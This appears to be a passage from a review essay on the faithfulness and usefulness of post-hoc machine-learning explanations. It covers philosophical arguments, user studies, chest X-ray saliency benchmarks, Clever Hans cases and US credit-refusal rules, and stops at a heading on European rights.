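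The comparison with the gas law is weakest where LIME gives a feature a score of zero. Physicists know why they can ignore the interactions between molecules and roughly when they no longer can. A LIME score may be zero because the feature doesn't matter, because the penalty term favours short explanations, or because the neighbourhood was so narrow that every coefficient vanished, as happened in the wine experiment of Gaudel and colleagues. The user can't tell from the explanation which of these is the cause. This is Rudin's third step again, and the gas law avoids it only because its limits are well known.

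Fleisher concedes that many current uses of these methods may be poorly supported, partly because the methods often give conflicting explanations. But he claims that there is no objection in principle to using them, and that we should judge an explanation model as we would a scientific model, by how well it fits and predicts what it represents.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also argues that falsehood itself is not the problem, and gives an example of an idealisation that failed. A model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM saved computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. The Dutch model distorted what people wanted to know, unlike the gas law, whose distortion makes no difference to the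 answer.

Sullivan suggests rules for telling these cases apart. One, which she calls map, requires the explanation model to give the same output as the predictor for every input. This rules out the surrogate that is wrong about every applicant with a foreign credit history. Another, elimination, requires the predictor's decision to stay the same after we remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The surrogate that attributes predictions of rearrest to race fails this test, since removing age and criminal history would change the predictor's decisions. Sullivan thinks that a successful explanation may have to satisfy both rules.

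Elimination is hard to apply without deciding what it means to remove a feature. In the lender's model, the gradient at (0.51, 0.50) gives income a score of zero. The explanation fails if removing income means setting it to zero, because the rating falls from 0.50 to 0, but passes if it means replacing income with 0.55, because the rating doesn't change. Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captures the rule. A test by Han and colleagues comes close. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and the results also depended on how they did so.

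Sullivan's verdict on existing methods is close to the critics'. LIME and SHAP don't satisfy map, and she doubts that they reliably satisfy elimination because people can manipulate them. Counterfactual explanations are also at risk, because although each one may be true of the predictor, choosing one from the many available implies that the others matter less. An idealisation can also fail at the last stage if users don't realise that it is one. Unlike physicists using the gas law, most loan applicants given a LIME explanation don't know that it is a simplification.

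*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows a more permissive standard from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a theory must fit what we can observe and be useful, but need not be literally true. This standard is sensible for forecasting a model's outputs. It is too weak to determine whether the model uses race if we observe only its outputs, because surrogates that use race and surrogates that don't might fit them equally well.

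### Trust without an explanation

Another reply to Rudin is that trust in a predictor need not come from explanations at all. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors may believe the results of an algorithm if it is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Doctors could be justified in believing that a dose is right without knowing how the system arrived at it, on four kinds of evidence:

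- Developers have tested it against known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- Similar systems have a good record.
- Experts have examined and endorsed it.

Durán and Jongsma are as sceptical of separate explanation models as Rudin is. They argue that someone who uses a second algorithm to make a black box transparent has no better reason to trust the second than the first, so the problem remains. This argument fits LIME a little less well, because anyone can read its linear formulas, but the user still lacks a reason to believe that the formula represents the predictor. The argument also doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because an inherently interpretable predictor has no second model. Their main objection to that proposal is that restricting medicine to such models could defeat the purpose of using AI. This assumes that interpretable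 models are less capable, which Rudin disputes.

They apply their claim only to belief, not to action. An algorithm may reliably warn that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, and others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can cite safety, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't settle which group is right.

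In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply in the same journal, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that Durán and Jongsma also describe transparency as necessary for reliability, which contradicts their claim that doctors can do without it. They also argue that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. For example, an algorithm might learn that patients from one postcode, which is near a toxic factory, tend to have more serious cancers. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may overestimate the danger, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because they can't observe what a tumour would have done if they hadn't removed it. If they could see that the algorithm used the postcode, somebody might remember that the factory had closed.

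Rudin's paper predates this exchange, but it contains an answer to the reliabilists. Anyone who trusts a medical AI system also has to trust its training data, and even new X-ray equipment can make the system less accurate. She mentions an air-quality model that rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires, while people were finding ash on their cars.

Average accuracy also doesn't help a person whose record contains a mistake. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If 1% of answers contain a typing error and the errors are independent, 73% of questionnaires have at least one, compared with 3% for a rule list with three inputs. A defendant can check three inputs and redo the calculation. This is a good argument for short, public models, but it has little to do with separate explanations, since a published formula with 130 inputs would have just as many typing errors.

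Accuracy tests justify relying on a prediction while conditions stay the same, and a faithful explanation can show people which changes would matter. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that users can benefit from certified outputs through professionals they already trust, without understanding the system's internals. Those professionals would still need a way to find out when the certificate no longer applies.

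### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation to tell them about the disease or climate that a network predicts, not just about the network. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't do this by itself. We test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes.

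They support this with three cases. In the first, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Experiments confirmed this, since swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Radiologists could tell the markers from signs of disease because they already knew what a marker was, not because of anything in the maps.

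Suppose the misleading feature is, as Oh and Jin suggest, the way staff position patients for the X-ray, and that it agrees with the signs of disease in every patient the researchers can test. A network that uses positioning then makes the same predictions as one that uses signs of disease, so researchers can't tell from accuracy on those patients which network has learned about the disease. More data of the same kind won't help. Researchers need a sick patient in the position usual for healthy ones, and they have to know enough about the disease and the hospital to create or find such a case.

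The last case is a model that agrees with the world for every possible input. Suppose that whether borrowers repay depends on the lower of two scores. The formulas $x_1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_2 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ both compute the lower score, so both are perfectly reliable, but faithful accounts of them describe different steps. At most one can match the steps by which borrowers default, and a scientist with the right formula has no better evidence for it than a colleague with the wrong one.

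This argument is convincing about mechanisms but less so about causes. Oh and Jin include causal and counterfactual relations in what they call structure. If a model correctly predicts the result of every possible intervention on its inputs, a faithful explanation reveals which inputs make a difference in the world, even if the steps in between remain unknown. Ordinary accuracy tests fall far short of that standard because they use observed cases in which nobody has intervened. The conclusion therefore holds for causes too when models are trained and tested in the usual way.

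Oh and Jin agree with the reliabilists that good predictions can justify believing a diagnosis. They also allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses about how a phenomenon works. But a feature becomes a serious candidate only when something outside the model supports it, such as established theory, similar evidence from a system scientists already understand, or an experiment that could prove it wrong.

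Building causal assumptions into the model doesn't remove the need for outside evidence. If researchers allow only models in which the disease affects the image through certain steps, a faithful explanation will include those steps because the researchers assumed them. Inherently interpretable models have the same limitation. A rule list may show exactly how it uses age to predict rearrest, but criminologists would still have to find out why younger people are arrested more often.

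## Studies of people who use explanations

Critics of post-hoc explanations assume that readers believe an explanation and act on it, which experiments with users can test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation must be faithful and also help people understand the model better. Most user studies test only whether people do better with explanations than without them, on tasks such as predicting a model's output or catching its mistakes.

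### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a predictor should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000. In some tests, the students studied examples, predicted the network's output for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In others, they saw an input and its output and had to predict the output after a change to the input. The networks were wrong on half of the inputs, so the students couldn't reliably predict the outputs just by working out the correct labels.

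Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). A network that classifies inputs by their resemblance to stored examples, and shows the closest one, raised accuracy by 9.5 points when the students had to predict the effect of a change. That explanation comes from the predictor itself, so it is not post-hoc. Anchors and a combination of four methods produced no clear gain. The paper makes 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped, so the two gains are tentative. The intervals are also wide enough that the other methods could have real benefits that the study didn't detect.

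One of the failures shows how locality can mislead a reader. The network gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The rating became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant", and "human" with "devoid". LIME had listed the three original words among its top five, but with weights below 0.04, and the constant in its formula was 0.91. According to that formula, the review would have stayed positive with all five words deleted. LIME had estimated the effect of deleting words, but the students needed to know the effect of replacing them. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after the students saw explanations.

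The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Higher ratings were not associated with better predictions, so asking people whether an explanation is helpful may be a poor way to measure whether it helps them.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, on a simple model. Participants used a linear regression to estimate apartment prices in New York. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the formula, which had either two features or eight. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and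 colleagues, 2019) also found, with 1,000 participants, that people became less accurate as they had to follow more operations.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad estimate than people who could not. The effect was small. A rough calculation from the published test statistic suggests that seeing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation between participants. But the effect appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new people.

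The explanation was the model's own formula, so it was perfectly faithful, but it still made people worse at catching the model's error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

Clinicians had a similar problem with heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from reasonably accurate models and others from deliberately biased ones, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map over the chest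 X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

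These maps offered a clue by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use it, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was relying on patients' age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. The same difficulty arose with the blurred backgrounds in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

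### Noticing a wrong explanation

People are not very good at recognising meaningless heat maps. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with the help of a model. Some saw sensible heat maps, and others saw maps that were random or highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the sensible maps 5.4 on average and the random ones 4.7. Most said the explanations seemed reasonable, even when the maps plainly did not focus on faces. The faulty maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, although the study could not rule out a moderate effect.

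Leaving an objectionable feature out of an explanation can be enough to make people trust a model. *How do I fool you?* (2019) studied 41 domain experts and a black box that used race and gender. Only 9.1% of those who saw the black box itself trusted it, but misleading explanations that left out both features led experts to trust it, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

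People notice some bad explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. For a moderately accurate classifier, nonsensical explanations produced the most mistrust. In *What did my car say?* (2025), 232 people took a simulated ride in a self-driving car. They rated its driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though it drove identically.

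Passengers can compare a self-driving car's explanation with the road, and people can compare a classifier's answers with what they already know, but neither comparison shows whether the explanation is faithful. "I braked for the cyclist" may describe the road accurately even if the network braked because of a shadow. The experts in *How do I fool you?* had no outside way to check which features the model used.

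### Data scientists and their tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that people who build models also miss problems when they use explanation tools. In the study, 11 data scientists used the tools on a dataset and model with six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about it. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in reading the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

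They then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations just as reasonable as the others did, and were no more likely to voice suspicion or to call the model unfit for use. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. Many thought they were the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

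Half of the participants used SHAP. The rest used a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. The second group read their plots more accurately, though this may be partly because the two tools draw different plots. Participants with more experience of machine learning rated the models less ready for use. This fits with *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study based on observing and interviewing 23 data scientists. It found that novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts cared more about efficiency and caution.

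A survey of this kind can't show whether data scientists would have done better without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this with 119 practitioners in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. Those who had plots from SHAP or an additive model spent about a fifth as long on the task as those with neither, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The paper's explanation is that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Such tools are meant partly to save time, but the practitioners seem to have saved it by skipping checks they needed. Interactive versions, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, did not help.

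### Trials in which explanations helped

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* is a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% when they saw only the AI's predictions to 82.7% when they also saw explanations, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Other positive results depend on study designs that favour explanations. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they read each scan first without the heat map and then again with it, so some of the gain may come from a second look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to follow it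 would also make them more accurate. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found only eight studies with a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

To find out whether people follow an AI system too readily, researchers have to include wrong advice and count the responses to it separately. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance test. The AI's answer was wrong for four of every ten questions. "Recovery" here means rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one:

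| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
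| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The seemingly large gap in recovery on the puzzles doesn't prove that fluent explanations hide errors. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences across the four kinds of AI support just missed statistical significance (p = .055). The predictions also came from different models: a language model for the written explanations and an image network for the probabilities. In another experiment, with 27 people, explanations made participants slightly more confident but no more accurate, whereas *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect on confidence.

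The LSAT result is much clearer. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the language model's explanations and 48.5% with the answer alone, and only the group given explanations did better than the AI's 60%. The paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, probably by mistake, so the evidence on recovery is less certain. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations helped more on the LSAT because the questions were also written, whereas people solving the puzzles had to translate the words back into shapes. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell whether this was the reason.

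I think it also matters whether people can check the explanation they read. With a logic question, they can find a flaw in the argument by reading it. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people who spoke only one language had to decide whether a machine translation was good enough to send. Written explanations improved their decisions, but highlighting the suspected errors did not. Tables of questions and answers that let them compare the original with the translation worked better still. People don't seem to need to be able to solve a problem themselves to check an explanation, since *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations helped even people who said they could not solve the problem.

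In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI but did not improve their average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral explanations or no explanation.

### Why better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness

The LSAT explanations helped because they were useful arguments about the questions. They would have been just as useful if the language model had reached its answers in a completely different way, so the results don't show whether a language model's explanations correctly describe its own reasoning. The results are also weak evidence about attributions, which give the reader no argument to check.

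Expert approval has the same limitation. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) found that experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM maps in 86.7% of evaluations, but it cautions that expert agreement can't show that the maps reflect the network's decision process. An explanation that fails to help people may still be faithful. The apartment formula was exact, but it made people worse at catching the mistake.

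The people in these experiments may also be better readers than ordinary users, such as loan applicants, who don't have to pass a test before receiving an explanation. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people predict AI decisions from attributions, kept 335 participants and excluded another 165 after a simple comprehension test.

None of these experiments measured the harm from instability. Someone given one explanation for one input has nothing to compare it with. The applicant at (0.51, 0.50) who reads that only credit history matters will never see the opposite explanation given to the applicant at (0.50, 0.51). To measure the effect, researchers could show people explanations of nearly identical inputs, together or separately, and see whether their decisions change. They could test the effect of faithfulness by planting a known cue in a model and giving people either a true or a false explanation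 of the same predictions. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues note in *Imperfections of XAI* that researchers have studied incorrect AI advice closely but neglected incorrect explanations.

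## Explanations in medicine, science, lending and law

A doctor who is told that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung will want to know where to look. Most diagnostic networks are trained only to detect whether a condition is present, because having radiologists outline it on thousands of images is slow and expensive. Saliency heat maps seem to show the location without those outlines, and clinical researchers often use them for this purpose.

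### Locating disease on an X-ray

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One collection had outlines of each pneumothorax, a pocket of air that can collapse the lung, and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. The researchers treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked region. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights.

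| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average map, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average map is the most informative comparison because it shows only where the disease was in other people and uses no information about the patient. For pneumonia, it beat every method except XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the image. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two other methods did not differ significantly from it, and four were worse. SmoothGrad even located pneumonia better when Arun and colleagues computed its maps from a network with random weights than when they used the trained one.

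The comparison is a little unfair to the saliency methods, because the average map and the specialised networks both used outlines that the classifier was not given. But this doesn't make the saliency maps more useful to a clinician trying to find the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the abnormality if people want to know its location.

They also repeated the test of scrambling a network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed this test on photographs in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, passed on both X-ray collections, while the plain gradient failed on one of them. The criterion for passing may explain these odd results. A method passed if scrambling changed its map at least as much as swapping in another patient's X-ray would. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that mostly traces edges gives similar maps for different patients and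 passes more easily. Gradient maps are grainy and differ between almost any two images, which makes the criterion much harder to meet. XRAI failed on both collections, although it was the best at finding disease.

A hospital that retrains its network may also get different maps. On a similarity scale where identical maps score 1, SmoothGrad maps from two separately trained copies of the same network scored 0.18 for pneumothorax, and XRAI maps scored 0.64. Two networks trained to draw the outlines scored 0.98. The two classifiers may have relied on different features, in which case their maps should differ, but a radiologist used to the old maps would still have to learn to read the new ones.

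Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared the maps with people. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and three others outlined them independently to show how well a human expert would do. The main measure was the overlap between two outlines $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the area they share divided by the area that either covers. Of the seven methods, Grad-CAM generally did best. Its average overlap was still about a quarter lower than the human experts', and its brightest pixel landed inside the outline about 29% less often.

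The results varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the experts' for lung lesions but 56% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces in part of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, intricate in shape or present in several places.

Some of the low overlap comes from the coarse grid that Grad-CAM uses. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires (0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the overlap for them was only 0.163. A map can be in the right place and still score low on a thin object. For example, a band that follows a tube exactly but is six times as wide has an overlap of 1/6, or 0.17.

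Predictions from three-dimensional scans are even harder to explain. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps and found that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core.

These studies measure whether a map finds the disease, not whether it is faithful to the network. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube. Doctors insert one to treat a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to use the tube as a sign of the condition. A faithful map would then score badly because it would highlight the tube, much of which lies outside the outline. Saporta and colleagues likewise say it is difficult to tell whether a bad score comes from the network or the saliency method. They also scored the maps only where the network had correctly found the condition, so their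 results give little information about the maps a doctor sees when the network is wrong.

### The case against and for heat maps in the clinic

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that even a well-placed heat map leaves out what a doctor most needs to know. If the map for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights part of one lung, that part may contain a real sign of infection, but also the edge of the heart, the texture of the image and perhaps a wire. The map doesn't show which of these the network used, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have hospitals validate the system thoroughly, including on patients from elsewhere, than require an explanation for each diagnosis. They accept that explanations can help developers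 audit a system.

Validation is a better way than a heat map to find out whether a network's diagnoses are usually right. It helps less with an individual patient whose X-ray the network has misread.

Costa da Silva (2026) defends post-hoc methods in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, which compares five explainers on three networks that detect breast cancer cells in small patches of lymph node tissue. He measured how much each explainer's output overlapped with pathologists' outlines and, separately, how far the network's probability fell on average as he replaced the pixels the explainer ranked highest with the image's mean colour.

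| Explainer | Overlap with pathologists, best network | Average fall in probability, all three networks | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME with square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Different methods did best on agreement with the pathologists and on the tests of the network's own behaviour. Costa da Silva concludes that the explainer should be chosen to suit the task. The running times in the last column limit that choice, because a slide can contain 10,000 to 50,000 patches. Grad-CAM++ would take 10 to 50 minutes for a whole slide, and SHAP would take between 39 hours and eight days. He suggests running SHAP only on patches where the network is unsure.

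He also finds it reassuring that different explainers highlighted similar areas. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A coefficient of 0.71 means that two maps share about 55% of the area that either covers (their IoU), and 0.52 means about 35%. Some overlap also arises by chance. Two unrelated maps that each highlight 40% of a patch have an expected Dice coefficient of about 0.40, so 0.52 may be only modest evidence of agreement. Explainers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network, for example because they all tend to highlight dark, high-contrast nuclei.

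He also argues that more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, which suggests that the networks learned real signs of cancer. The correlation was 0.81 across 15 combinations of explainer and network. But there were only three networks, which would rank in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six.

The fall in probability has its own problems, as the pixel-deletion experiments showed. Costa da Silva's stronger argument is practical: an inherently interpretable network needs a new design and fresh training, whereas a hospital can apply Grad-CAM++ to a network that regulators have already approved. He doesn't claim that the maps are therefore clinically useful, and says pathologists would have to test them first. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* defends Grad-CAM on similarly narrow grounds, as a check on plausibility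 and an aid to communication. Experts in that study found strong agreement between the map and their own reasoning in 74.7% of cases. The maps performed poorly on staining artefacts, overlapping cells and unusual immature cells, where a second opinion matters most.

Few studies have tested how explanations affect clinicians. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, found 14 suitable studies of breast imaging. Five of them judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none measured the effect on the people reading the scans or on their work. The trials described earlier, in which explanations helped clinicians only some of the time, are exceptions.

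### Catching a network that uses the wrong cue

Post-hoc explanations have their best record in exposing bad models. One example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements by the questioner. The paper describes a classifier, of an older type than a deep network, that was good at recognising horses in a well-known collection of photographs. Heat maps showed that it often relied on the bottom corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier detected a horse.

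The experiment with the pasted tag is much better evidence than the heat map. The map gave the researchers an idea to test, and testing it on the classifier itself settled the question. If the map had been wrong, they would have wasted a few minutes on the test.

A similar case arose in materials science in October 2026. X-rays scattering off a crystal produce sharp peaks, called Bragg reflections, at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. A group at Case Western Reserve University led by Redad Mehdi trained two networks to estimate the amounts of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from such patterns. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks were trained first on everyday photographs and last on only 250 measured patterns, but one was also trained on simulated patterns in between. Both were highly accurate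 in conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests then showed that the network trained without simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections.

The two networks had about the same accuracy, so accuracy could not have distinguished them. A network that relies on the background may well fail on another laboratory's instrument, and users would otherwise discover this only after trusting it. The robustness tests also supported the conclusion, so it doesn't depend on the maps alone.

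Explanations can also suggest what to measure. In *Deep learning with reflection high-energy electron diffraction images to predict cation ratio* (2025), a network learned to predict a thin film's strontium content from the pattern made by electrons bouncing off its surface. Researchers used saliency maps to identify particular features of the pattern, then devised two simple measurements from them that correlated strongly with the strontium content. They could check these measurements against the films directly, so it hardly matters whether the maps were faithful to the network.

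In all three cases, people used an explanation to form a suspicion or an idea and then tested it on something else. An explainer can be wrong quite often and still be useful for that. Using an explanation to show that a network has no such fault is far more demanding, because the explainer must be reliable when it finds nothing.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 networks use a wrong cue, and that heat maps expose it in half of them. The maps are worth making, because they reveal 100 bad networks. But the other 100 are among the 900 networks whose maps look normal, so a clean map only lowers the chance of a wrong cue from 20% to 11%, which is still far too high to certify a network. If heat maps can't show the cue, as with the faint blur in the experiments on unsuspected cues, even a hundred clean maps don't lower the chance at all.

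Rare cues are easy to miss. Someone who looks at ten randomly chosen horse photographs has an 11% chance of seeing none with the tag. If only one photograph in a hundred had the tag, the chance of missing it after looking at a hundred would be 37%. Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this by having a computer sort thousands of heat maps into groups with similar patterns, so that a person had to inspect only the groups. This makes faults easier to find, but a fault that leaves no trace in the maps will not form a group.

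### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender who refuses credit to give applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official interpretation of the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Reasons taken from a surrogate that imitates the lender's decisions using other features would not meet this requirement, however high the surrogate's fidelity.

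A surrogate that names the right features might satisfy the rule, which requires little else. Under the official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The interpretation also lets lenders that use a points system pick the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

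Both methods are attributions with a baseline, and they can disagree. Take an applicant with 20 points for income and 25 for credit history:

| Comparison group | Average points, income | Average points, credit history | Shortfall, income | Shortfall, credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 30 | 32 | 10 | 7 |
| All applicants | 33 | 40 | 13 | 15 |

The main reason for the refusal is income in the first row and credit history in the second. Both notices would be lawful, and each would accurately describe a real comparison. For decades, US law has in effect allowed more than one correct explanation for a refusal.

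A points system assigns points to each factor, but the lender in the earlier examples, who rates applicants by the lower of two scores, has no such points to report. Suppose the pass mark is 0.40 and an applicant scores 0.30 for income and 0.35 for credit history. Either score alone is low enough to cause a refusal. The gradient is (1, 0), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (0.30, 0), so a notice based on either method would list only income. If the applicant then doubled the income score to 0.60, the rating would rise only to 0.35 and the lender would refuse again. Shapley values with a zero baseline are (0.15, 0.15), so a notice based on them would list both factors.

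In its Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This position is close to Rudin's, but it requires lenders to show that the explanation is right rather than banning post-hoc methods.

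A circular is only the bureau's interpretation of the law, and the bureau can withdraw it without changing the regulation. The regulation itself requires specific, principal reasons, with no exception for neural networks.

### European rights to an explanation

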